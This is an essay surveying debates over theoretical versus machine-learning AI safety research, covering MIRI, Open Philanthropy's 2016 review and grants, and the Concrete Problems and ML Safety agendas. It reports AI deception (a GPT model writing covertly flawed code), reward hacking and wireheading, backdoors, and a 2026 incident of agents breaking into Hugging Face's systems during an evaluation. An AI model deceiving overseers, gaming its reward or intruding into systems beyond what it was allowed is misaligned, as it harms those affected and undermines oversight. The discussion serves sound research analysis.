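The objection is a good reason not to treat a well-behaved chatbot as proof that its successors will be safe, but a weaker reason to stop experimenting, since Yudkowsky allows that researchers can produce some of the later problems early. The objection is also hard to test. Soares wrote that he did not expect much more evidence before the sharp left turn than people already had, so good results on current models are little evidence against his view. Much of his argument relies on the comparison with evolution, which Yudkowsky also uses and describes as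 the only known case of its kind.

Soares didn't have a faster alternative either. He thought that theoretical work of the kind MIRI supported would take about a century to succeed at the pace of the previous decade. In *A central AI alignment problem*, published just before, he said he was pessimistic largely because so few people worked on the central problems. He made an exception for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, and wanted more people to pursue it. So even in his view, some research worth doing requires machine learning skills.

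### Aaronson's test for a science

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, stayed out of AI safety for years and then spent a year working on it at OpenAI. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, he explained that scientists can't make progress on even the most important problem without a clear mathematical theory or experimental data to show them when they are wrong. Quantum computing had an exact theory long before it had interesting experiments, while deep learning had the experiments first. For decades AI alignment had neither, and much of it struck Aaronson as close to theology. Language models persuaded him that this had changed, because people could now find out which safety measures work.

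Aaronson was somewhat unfair to MIRI. Logical induction has exact definitions and proofs, so any competent mathematician can check it for errors. But it is a theory of how to reason about mathematics, and nobody has a comparable theory of what makes an AI system safe. Christiano's programme did no better on this test in 2016, when he had neither a theory nor a list of experiments.

Yudkowsky could object that data from harmless systems do not bear on dangerous ones. Aaronson answers that the ability to deceive will probably develop gradually, like other abilities, so people will see clumsy attempts long before competent ones. When someone asked a GPT model for a sorting program that secretly mishandled the number five, it wrote code with a condition openly named "not five". Aaronson judged it about as good at deceit as a preschooler. He concedes that if systems jumped from this to plotting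 against humanity, Yudkowsky would be right and the problem would look impossible.

Christiano adds that if there is no continuous path from current systems to dangerous ones, there may be less to worry about. This doesn't follow, because a sudden jump is what Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

A later incident gives Aaronson some support. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation, and people in the field now cite this as a concrete example of misalignment that researchers can study. A serious failure can therefore appear in a system that people survive, though not every important kind of failure necessarily will.

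### "Orthodox" and "Reform"

Aaronson published *Reform AI Alignment* in November 2022, about halfway through his year at OpenAI. It divided people who worry about AI into two camps named after branches of Judaism. The "Orthodox" camp centred on Yudkowsky and MIRI, and the "Reform" camp included Aaronson and, he thought, a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies. He listed eight differences. In his account, Reform researchers study existing systems because these are one of the only sources of feedback on safety ideas, while the Orthodox consider the dangers of such systems trivial. Reform researchers also want mainstream science to join in, while the Orthodox reject its norms as too slow. The other differences include views on public outreach, misuse by people and how suddenly AI might become dangerous.

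One reader complained that the framing was aggressive and that the labels split the real groups instead of separating them from each other. For example, many people who don't expect doom are still wary of public advocacy. Another reader went through the list and agreed with Reform on five points, Orthodox on two and neither on one. This supports the complaint about the labels, since someone can believe in experiments on current models without holding the rest of the Reform views.

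Daniel Kokotajlo, who later left OpenAI and warned publicly about AI, defended the Orthodox side and called half of the eight descriptions unfair. He said the Orthodox would love mainstream science to get involved but doubted that it could change quickly enough. He thought "repudiating its norms" was a fair description if it meant sending research straight to AI companies without waiting for prestigious journals, but in that case the two camps disagreed about strategy, not standards of evidence. He accepted Aaronson's description of the Orthodox position on existing systems, and asked how anyone could learn from an image generator's failures which methods would work on an AGI that might be deceiving its developers.

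Isaac Grosof, another reader, argued that if safety techniques become standard across the industry now, developers will already be using them when dangerous systems arrive. This is a reason to work on existing systems even if we learn little from them, and to work closely with ML researchers. But early adoption helps only if the techniques still work on those later systems.

### A theory of agency for neural networks

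Ngo (2026) writes in *What just happened?* that Christiano's prediction about methods has proved correct. Developers are much closer to AGI than they were in 2016, and in his view they have learned nothing fundamentally new about intelligence since then. Christiano had claimed only that the prediction had a more than 10% chance of being right, so his argument is now stronger than when he made it.

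Ngo criticizes Christiano for considering too few ways of combining theory with machine learning. Christiano treated a deep understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build a different, safer kind of AI from scratch. Ngo wants to use that understanding to align neural networks that companies build without it. He suspects that Christiano missed this option by treating building an AGI and aligning it as separate steps, when developers will probably apply alignment techniques throughout development. The name "prosaic AI alignment" added to the confusion because it can mean either aligning prosaic AI, which Christiano seems to have intended, or aligning AI in a prosaic way, which leaves no room for new theory.

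John Wentworth's research is an example of what Ngo has in mind. As Soares describes it, Wentworth suspects that useful concepts share a mathematical format that depends on the world and not on the mind that uses them. If so, people who understood the format could find the concepts inside an AGI and perhaps choose which of them it pursues. Soares doubts the hypothesis but says that success would solve a large part of the problem.

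Ngo's option weakens the case for making AI safety a subfield of machine learning more than it weakens Christiano's own argument. Christiano's premises identify the systems researchers should worry about, and they are compatible with almost any method of aligning those systems. A theorist outside machine learning could therefore accept all of these premises and keep doing theory, provided that it eventually applies to neural networks, though nobody has yet produced such a theory.

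Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on supervising AI systems, defended the experimental approach in a reply to Ngo. He argued that researchers who skip simple methods can't tell why a complicated one works. For instance, debate between two models might seem to succeed only because the training also used human labels. He also prefers to judge ideas by their practical uses, because researchers easily convince themselves that they have made progress when they haven't. Ngo answered that asking whether a method works yields little information, and that scientists learn more by trying to explain things that surprise them. He praised several experimental studies of neural networks for doing this, so he and Marks disagree mainly about which experiments to run.

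They disagree more sharply about the plan these experiments are meant to support. Marks hopes developers can use each generation of AI systems to help make the next one safe, as long as none of them takes over. Ngo replied that developers have no reliable measure of how close a system is to taking over, so the plan could appear to be working until it failed.

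## How Open Philanthropy chose between the two paths

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had money to divide between theoretical and experimental work, and it had to decide how much to give MIRI. It found MIRI's work so hard to assess that it first organised a review of five recent results. The following year Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, published rough probabilities that highly reliable agent design (HRAD) would help anyone build aligned AI. This is the only documented case of a major funder comparing the two paths and giving numbers.

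### The 2016 review

MIRI picked the five results from its previous 18 months of work. Open Philanthropy asked it to favour results by newer staff, to learn what another hire would add. Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, read the four results that MIRI had written up, with two advisors reading each. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student gave outside opinions on how new, sound and difficult the results were, while the advisors concentrated on whether such work would reduce the risk from AI. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda, and Open Philanthropy's staff and advisors then met for a day to compare impressions.

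Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, wrote down in advance how he expected the reviews to go. He later published these forecasts with his replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

| Paper | Aim | Soares's forecast that an outside reviewer would call it good | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Let a theorem-proving program reason about its own proofs | 10% | Impressive work that few people could have done |
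| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft) | Define good estimates of answers that are too costly to compute | 25% | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Give mathematical claims probabilities that respect the logical relations between them | 20% | Little enthusiasm, and an algorithm far too slow to use |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Learn how often claims of a certain kind turn out to be true | 8% | One outsider found gaps in the proofs, and another thought it added very little |

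The fifth result was logical induction, which became MIRI's best-known theorem. MIRI had not written it up and asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential, so the outside reviewers never saw it. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after a presentation in person. Soares thought *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* were not very compelling separately. They interested MIRI because the simplest ways of achieving the two papers' aims conflicted, and resolving that conflict led to logical induction.

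Soares correctly predicted that most reviewers would be lukewarm and that some would complain that *Asymptotic Convergence* ignored standard shortcuts. He was wrong about the theorem-proving paper. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the *Asymptotic Convergence* result incorrect, but MIRI had to publish clarifications of the proofs. MIRI had warned that reviewers without time for long discussions would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right about this, lukewarm reviews were weak evidence. This was convenient for MIRI to believe, but Open Philanthropy could not find a better test.

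The best-received paper was about how a system can approve its own successors. Its method lets a program approve an update that can approve further updates, for any fixed number of generations, though each generation can approve one fewer than the last. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One advisor called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it less promising than usual as safety research. The advisor doubted that a problem about proofs would affect AI systems, because they expected these systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb. Soares answered that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that cannot work.

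Another advisor gave double Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, as an example of better research. In ordinary Q-learning, a program estimates how much reward each action will bring and treats the highest estimate as the value of its situation. Because the estimates contain errors, the highest one tends to be too high, which makes the program overconfident. Double Q-learning fixes this by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it. Soares agreed that this kind of research was good but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI.

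He traced most of the disagreement to two beliefs. He thought that aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning would be harder than the advisors expected. He also gave basic research a better chance than they did of changing which kind of advanced AI people built first. Later events count against the second belief, since companies kept scaling up neural networks and MIRI's research did not divert them.

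### The verdict and the first grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research the funder might support. According to its summary, its advisors thought the five results together were roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. They agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

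The funder called its judgement of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative". It had trouble finding people clearly qualified to assess the work, and some advisors thought that versions of the agenda could be valuable if MIRI pursued them well. Christiano, who had thought about these problems longer than the other advisors, was the most optimistic about MIRI.

Open Philanthropy's "intuition" was that research on AI risk works best when closely tied to advanced machine learning, so it also counted MIRI's lack of hands-on machine learning experience against MIRI. The review is better evidence about the papers it covered than about where safety research belongs, because the reviewers read papers by only one organisation and did not compare research done inside machine learning with research done outside it.

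Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) announced as its largest grant so far, rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years that would have let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. The funder wanted to allow for the chance that it had misjudged MIRI's research, and to support people who looked for ways standard approaches could fail. It also gave MIRI credit for describing the alignment problem early and in detail, and for the time its staff had spent on the review. MIRI had recently started a second agenda based on machine learning, which the funder thought might turn out better than the first.

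### Dewey's estimates

Dewey's 2017 memo, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, began with the best case for HRAD that he could find. This was MIRI's simple argument for putting theory first: designers who don't understand how a system should reason will make mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic. Dewey and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write more detailed versions, but did not find them persuasive.

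Soares called this a decent summary but clarified what he meant by minor mistakes. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The choice looked trivial, but it has caused security holes ever since. Soares worried that early choices like this one would make a system very hard to align later. He did not expect every small bug to cause a disaster.

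Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix the behaviour of a real AI system. If HRAD were going to apply to advanced systems, he expected some early results to be useful for current ones. Developers would also have to approximate the ideal theory, and the approximation might require too many resources or lose the properties that made the theory attractive. For example, a neural network that predicts its next input could in principle be described as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but that description might not help anyone understand how the network works or how it could fail. Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from the systems of 2017.

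Dewey put the chance that a mature HRAD would help significantly at about 20%, because few AI researchers supported it and he doubted whether it would apply. This estimate assumes that HRAD succeeds as a research programme and that people do relatively little other alignment research.

**Would it still help if people did other alignment research?** Dewey put the chance at about 10%, which he considered the relevant number for funding decisions. The drop from 20% means he expected other research to make HRAD unnecessary in about half the cases where it would have helped by itself.

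The other research Dewey had in mind was "learning to reason from humans", which he based largely on Christiano's work. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. A very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system could also learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask for help before doing anything risky. Dewey thought this would not require a perfect copy of human judgement, because even a rough model of what people want would include not killing them.

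He was about 75% confident that such research was more promising than HRAD. This is not the probability that the research will succeed, so multiplying the numbers together doesn't give his 10%. He admitted that his arguments were loose, that almost nobody had worked on the approach, and that some failures might appear only in very capable systems. But he expected at least some informative failures to come earlier, when researchers could still respond to them.

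Dewey also chose 10% out of respect for MIRI's staff. He thought they had considered AI risk carefully and had a good record, so it would be wrong to give their view only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his. Colleagues, advisors and MIRI staff disputed parts of the memo before he published it, and he thought it very likely that he had misjudged something. The numbers are best read as one well-informed person's judgment of the arguments.

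### Why he still favoured some funding

Field-building also affected how much money Dewey thought HRAD should get. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. HRAD was worse at this than other alignment research because it attracted few AI researchers.

Replaceability favoured HRAD, since other funders and researchers were more likely to neglect it. To use invented numbers, suppose one project has a 10% chance of being useful and nobody else will pay for it, while another has a 40% chance of being useful and a 90% chance of being funded by someone else. Funding the first adds a 10% chance of useful work that wouldn't otherwise happen, while funding the second adds only 4%. AI researchers' indifference to HRAD made it less useful for field-building but gave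 a funder more reason to support it.

MIRI could also expand its work on HRAD if it had more money, whereas other technical safety grants usually took a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time as well.

Dewey thought the difference in field-building made other technical work the better investment, but he still wanted to support some HRAD research. He wanted enough of it to keep producing evidence about whether it applied to real systems, and to give other AI researchers a chance to encounter it and change their minds. He thought MIRI was about the right size for this. One commenter suspected he would have said the same if MIRI had been half or twice as large, and his three considerations don't imply a particular amount. Another commenter asked why a funder with so much money and so few good projects would hold back.

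### What a lack of interest can show

Dewey expected that if HRAD were good basic research on AI, a reasonable number of AI researchers would recognise it, even if its style was unfamiliar. He considered whether they disliked it for social reasons, because MIRI was outside academia and its papers did not read like academic ones, but he doubted that this was the whole explanation. The reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and praised some of the work, which he would not expect if they had dismissed it as the product of outsiders. He was also confident that his technical advisors understood the alignment problem and had judged the research on its merits, and he thought their assessment was probably the most important piece of evidence on this point.

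Dewey also pointed out that other ideas from MIRI had caught on. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, were publishing on how to specify human values and how to keep a system open to correction. If AI researchers were ignoring MIRI, we would expect them to have ignored these topics too. But the topics may have caught on because they were easier to study with existing methods, so the comparison does not show that HRAD was less important.

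Dewey gave a counterexample to his own inference. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously told him so. Yet it had won far fewer supporters among professional philosophers than he would expect of such good work, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He had no comparable testimony from AI researchers who had studied HRAD closely, so he did not explain its lack of support in the same way. This distinction is reasonable, but it means his judgement depended on a handful of expert opinions in both cases.

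Soares had already given another explanation in his reply to the 2016 reviewers. He said MIRI chose questions that didn't suit the established methods of computer science because it hoped some of them were neglected but not especially hard. He called this "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches", and gave it as one reason for doing the research in a non-profit. One reviewer had complained that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities", which is roughly what one would expect if the strategy was working.

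Reviewers would also be indifferent if the research was weak. Soares's explanation makes their indifference weaker evidence against HRAD, but it provides no evidence in favour. He admitted that mathematical intuitions about which problems to pursue are very hard to pass on, and hoped that MIRI would eventually be easier to judge by whether it solved its chosen problems.

Wei Dai objected to the other half of Dewey's comparison, arguing that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. It had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's, and some people who had examined it, including some at MIRI, had not written down their criticisms. Dai considered Christiano's approach one of the most promising available, but thought it was much too early to use it as a reason to value MIRI's work less.

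Christiano replied that his approach was easier to criticise because he was already writing code for it, and that MIRI would run into many of the same problems later. Dewey added that he still found the case for HRAD harder to understand than the case for Christiano's work, despite putting much more effort into HRAD. Both answers are somewhat persuasive, but neither makes up for the missing criticism. Dewey himself wrote in his memo that little work had been done on learning to reason from humans.

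A commenter then pointed out that all four technical advisors on the MIRI grant either had a background in machine learning or favoured an ML-based approach to alignment, which made them likely critics of MIRI's theoretical approach. Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted comparable sceptics, such as HRAD researchers, when it considered a grant to OpenAI, where both Christiano and Amodei worked. Another participant defended the choice of Christiano as an advisor, since he had started out on MIRI's approach and knew its work better than almost anyone outside MIRI, but agreed that the public explanation of the OpenAI grant looked poor.

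### Lessons from cryonics and nanotechnology

Open Philanthropy also had a historical reason to care about relations with machine learning researchers. Muehlhauser (2017) studied how young fields had grown, and chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research in mid-2016. Two of these fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, had grown very slowly. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and only about 250 people had been frozen since the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build things with tiny machines that bond atoms together very precisely.

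Advocates in both fields wrote for the public before they had done much technical work, and got a lot of media attention. This annoyed scientists in the adjacent fields of cryobiology and chemistry, who thought that ideas without good evidence were getting more attention than their own research. The advocates also spoke dismissively of these scientists, whose help they needed.

The scientists pushed back. According to a history by a supporter of cryonics, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue, changed the rules of professional societies to keep them out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. In nanotechnology, the American government started a large national programme in 2003 but mostly excluded Eric Drexler, who had founded the field. Its money went to more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, which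 is now what most people mean by "nanotechnology".

MIRI had done some of the same things, spending years on public writing and conferences before making technical research its main activity in 2013. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid that working on it would associate them with MIRI. The history of nanotechnology also illustrates a danger of putting safety research inside machine learning, since an established field can take over a new field's name and leave out the idea that motivated its founders.

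But the precedents are weak evidence. Muehlhauser stressed that he had looked at them quickly and that both fields might have stayed small because their central claims were doubtful. His study also includes outsiders who annoyed an established profession and succeeded. Early scholars of law and economics built careers on telling other lawyers that nearly everything they believed was wrong. Bioethicists took over much of American medical ethics from doctors in the 1970s and 1980s. The medical profession had neglected the subject, and courts and government commissions needed someone to consult. Philanthropists supported the bioethicists early on with perhaps $10–20 million.

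Bioethics is the more useful comparison for AI policy, because a regulator can listen to outside experts even if the profession resents them. Technical alignment research depends more on the goodwill of the people who train AI systems, since they have to adopt its methods. Relations between safety researchers and machine learning researchers were never as bad as in cryonics. By 2015 leading AI researchers had signed the Puerto Rico letter, and Russell, one of the best-known people in the field, was working on alignment. Muehlhauser's cases are a good reason for safety researchers not to insult machine learning researchers, but they don't show that a separate community must fail.

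### The grants that followed

In 2015 Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the Future of Life Institute's call for research proposals, part of a programme funded by Elon Musk. Its later grants went mostly to groups closer to mainstream AI research. In August 2016 it awarded $500,000 to MIRI and about $5.6 million over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. As part of that arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Because the grant also bought influence over OpenAI, its size does not simply reflect how highly Open Philanthropy rated OpenAI's safety research.

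Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed MIRI's funding sooner than planned and raised it to $3.75 million over three years. The new grant came to $1.25 million a year, close to the $1.5 million Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016, and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. One reason for the increase was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several other AI safety grants, so a larger one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

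The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Dewey had lacked this kind of testimony when he declined to excuse HRAD's poor reception. But the review came from one person and concerned the quality of one theorem more than its use in building safe AI. Open Philanthropy said it was still sceptical of MIRI's research because of its advisors' opinions, though it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. OpenAI's grant was still eight times as large per year as MIRI's.

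## Safety agendas written for machine learning researchers

Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI's papers in 2016. In June of that year, its four technical advisors and two colleagues published their own agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper described five problems on which machine learning researchers could start experiments immediately. The six worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, so they were asking other researchers in their own field to take up the subject.

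### Five problems for a cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design of an AI system. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office.

The designers of a cleaning robot may give it the wrong objective. If they reward it only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, which is a negative side effect. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision. This is reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the formal objective but defeats the designers' purpose.

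Scalable oversight is the problem of getting good behaviour from a system when its designers know the right objective but can only occasionally check whether the system is meeting it. For example, a robot cleaning an office should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask everyone there about every object.

Other accidents come from the learning process. A robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket, so it needs safe exploration. A robot that learned its job in a factory may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash a pet because it has never seen one before. Researchers call this difference between the training environment and the one where the robot is used distributional shift.

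Preventing side effects is one such problem that can take a lot of thought. Penalising the robot for the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the room's present state, sᵢ, and its initial state, s₀, is an obvious remedy, but it would make the robot resist every change, including those that people make. Designers could instead compare the room with how it would be if the robot had done nothing, but this fails when doing nothing is itself harmful, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

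Researchers could also penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings, measured in bits of information. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. The penalty could even lead the robot to break a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later. These conceptual puzzles are much like MIRI's, except that a student can test each penalty in a simulated room.

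### Why the agenda was about accidents

Most public discussion of AI accidents at the time was about superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues thought that researchers could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which tended to produce imprecise speculation. They argued that the five problems would matter more as systems learned by trial and error, worked in more complex environments and acted with less supervision.

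"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" placed MIRI in a "futurist community" and noted that it had studied a few of the same issues at a more philosophical level. One was wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward signal. Reward hacking is a more general version of this problem. The agenda therefore partly presented existing problems in a new way and partly drew on older machine learning research into exploration and distributional shift.

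Amodei and colleagues expected empirical work on practical problems to help with both short-term and long-term risks. They are right only if small accidents and catastrophic ones have similar causes, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Amodei and colleagues do not argue that the causes are similar, and say only that the risk of larger accidents is harder to gauge.

### Raji and Dobbe's objection

Other critics thought the agenda was too far removed from accidents that had already happened. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a workshop paper by Raji and Dobbe (2024), compared three of the five problems with real cases. Raji and Dobbe had both worked at the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social effects of AI.

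For safe exploration, they chose self-driving cars, which companies test on public roads. In two fatal crashes, people failed to use the safety mechanisms they had. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone. The software had failed to identify her, but American accident investigators blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". Managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did. In a 2016 Tesla crash, the driver could have overridden the automatic system but relied on it too much to do so in time.

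Their example of a side effect was the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest exposed subscribers' private viewing records, and some subscribers sued. The harm came from a company's decision about whose interests counted, not from a robot misunderstanding its instructions. Their example for scalable oversight was IBM's Watson, on which a Texas cancer centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept Watson from being trained on patient records, so it was trained on guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved an important new drug on evidence from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations.

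Raji and Dobbe concluded that safety researchers should study engineering practice, test their problems against real cases, and give affected people a say in what counts as safe. The cases show that a working safety mechanism may not prevent an accident, but not that the technical problems are the wrong ones, since a car that had recognised the pedestrian would not have needed an attentive operator. Dobbe later made the same complaint about the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

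### The 2021 agenda

Five years after the first agenda, two of its authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, helped write a successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The paper defined ML safety as machine learning research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on "long-term and long-tail risks". Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, was a doctoral student at Berkeley.

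"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" divides the work into four areas. Robustness means withstanding attacks and unusual situations, such as a stop sign printed on someone's shirt. Monitoring means detecting hazards, including hidden backdoors. For example, an attacker might train a face recognition system to open a door for anyone who wears a certain piece of jewellery. Alignment means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. Systemic safety means using machine learning against wider dangers, such as cyberattacks on the organisations that run AI systems.

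Hendrycks and colleagues based their case for starting safety work early on ordinary engineering, so accepting it required no opinion about superintelligence. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense, according to which engineers make about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety early in development. They also argued that competition leads companies to cut corners, as when Boeing rushed the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people.

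Researchers have used both agendas to outline the subject. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) introduces AI safety through the problems in the 2016 agenda, then those in the 2021 agenda.

### Pragmatic AI Safety

In 2022 Hendrycks and his collaborator Thomas Woodside explained the strategy in a series of online posts called Pragmatic AI Safety. They thought theoretical work like MIRI's had made little progress and could not employ many people. In their view, safety teams at AI companies learned faster from experiments but often failed to separate safety work clearly from capabilities work. Hendrycks and Woodside proposed adding a third approach with three pillars.

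One pillar was to copy the working practices of machine learning. Researchers there break a distant goal into small experimental problems that many people can work on step by step. They measure contributions objectively, spread their effort over a portfolio of priorities, and have to convince anonymous reviewers that their work is valuable. They are competitive and impatient with nonsense, and they need a long record of results to succeed. Hendrycks and Woodside admitted that conferences and citations work badly in many ways. But they thought no other community had done as well at solving technical AI problems, and gave protein folding and superhuman poker as examples.

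Both examples have a clear measure of success, so they don't show that the same practices work for problems that lack one. Research on adversarial robustness had followed these practices for years and is a better test.

Hendrycks and Woodside's other pillars were to avoid advancing capabilities and to treat safety as a social problem as well as a technical one. Regulation, incentives and safety culture matter too, as Raji and Dobbe had argued, citing the Uber crash. Hendrycks and Woodside gave this as a reason to involve the whole machine learning community, including researchers in China.

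In comments for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, Hendrycks had already proposed that over a third of machine learning researchers should work on safety. He argued that a few people with the purest motives could not produce enough small improvements, and that a larger community would make safety methods cheaper and developers readier to adopt them. He would recruit these researchers with interesting problems and prestige instead of philosophical arguments. He also told the existing alignment community to stop sneering at people working on near-term problems.

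### Leaving out existential risk

The 2021 agenda does not mention existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In the fifth Pragmatic AI Safety post, Hendrycks explained that much of the academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". In the newsletter he added that he and his co-authors had avoided the term "AGI" because it might alienate readers. They had only hinted at existential risks or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe".

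This made the agenda useful to more people. A researcher who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can still think backdoors are worth detecting. The published reasons were sincere, though incomplete, since Hendrycks did think present risks mattered. He expected researchers who would not deal with familiar risks to be even harder to interest in unprecedented ones.

But readers could not assess a reason that the agenda left out. The agenda recommends anomaly detection, which flags unusual inputs or behaviour, as a way to warn operators and catch malicious users. In the newsletter, Hendrycks called it indispensable for detecting deceptive AI systems. Someone who has read only the agenda might build a detector for odd photographs and have no reason to ask whether it would work on a system that disguises its behaviour as normal. Leaving out the motive therefore makes it easier for researchers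 to drift towards whatever is convenient to publish.

Writing this way could also damage trust. Hendrycks gave his explanation openly, but where safety researchers would read it, so they and academics got different accounts of the same work. An academic who found out later might reasonably wonder what else the authors had toned down.

The agenda did not discuss existential risk openly, but nine months later, in June 2022, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) did. It also offered a worksheet for researchers to analyse how their papers affected that risk. The short gap suggests that the agenda could have been open about existential risk too, though not that it would then have reached as many people.

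### The rule against capabilities externalities

A plan to recruit thousands of researchers makes capabilities externalities more dangerous, because many small ones add up. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore wanted safety researchers to leave work on general capabilities to others, and to show with measurements that their safety methods did not improve general capabilities.

In *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk to other researchers, Hendrycks said he wanted research to improve safety by more than the general improvement in models already would. He wanted to prevent cases where someone trains a model on ten times more data, its score on a safety test rises, and they publish this as progress in safety. In such cases the model has become better at almost everything, and the score would have risen anyway as companies built larger models.

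The rule affects which problems researchers should choose. Hendrycks recommends working on honesty (whether a model says what it believes) rather than truthfulness (whether what it says is true), because making a model truthful involves making it more accurate, which is already the main aim of machine learning. He also favors teaching models about wellbeing and fairness over training them on which summaries or films people like, because people tend to prefer the output of smarter models. RLHF, which trains on such preferences, is the most disputed case.

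Developers may be reluctant to adopt a method that strictly follows the rule. Hendrycks's example is "power-averseness", training a system not to acquire more power than its task requires. This restricts what the system can do, so it doesn't advance capabilities, but he concedes that it could make the system less valuable to companies and armies. Companies adopt safety methods without outside pressure when the methods also improve the product, but other methods may need regulation or a strong safety culture, which is perhaps why Pragmatic AI Safety included both.

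### Measuring how safety scores follow capabilities

For each research area, Hendrycks asked how much general progress in AI would help with the problem, and how much progress on the problem would help AI in general. Only the second effect is a capabilities externality. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks co-wrote, measured something closer to the first by testing whether more capable models automatically score better on safety benchmarks. If they do, a company can present an ordinary improvement in capabilities as progress in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

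They first gave each model a single capabilities score, based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the first principal component, PC₁, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks that varies most across the models. The capabilities score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, the weighted sum of its rescaled results. For the 26 chat models in the study, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation across the benchmarks.

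They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, where higher always means safer. Spearman's correlation compares only how the two sets of scores rank the models. With n models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks.

Here is an example with five models and invented results.

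| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capabilities score | Ethics quiz | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −1.79 | 55 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 10 | −1.29 | 60 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 0 | 72 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 1.29 | 70 | 70 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 1.79 | 85 | 40 |

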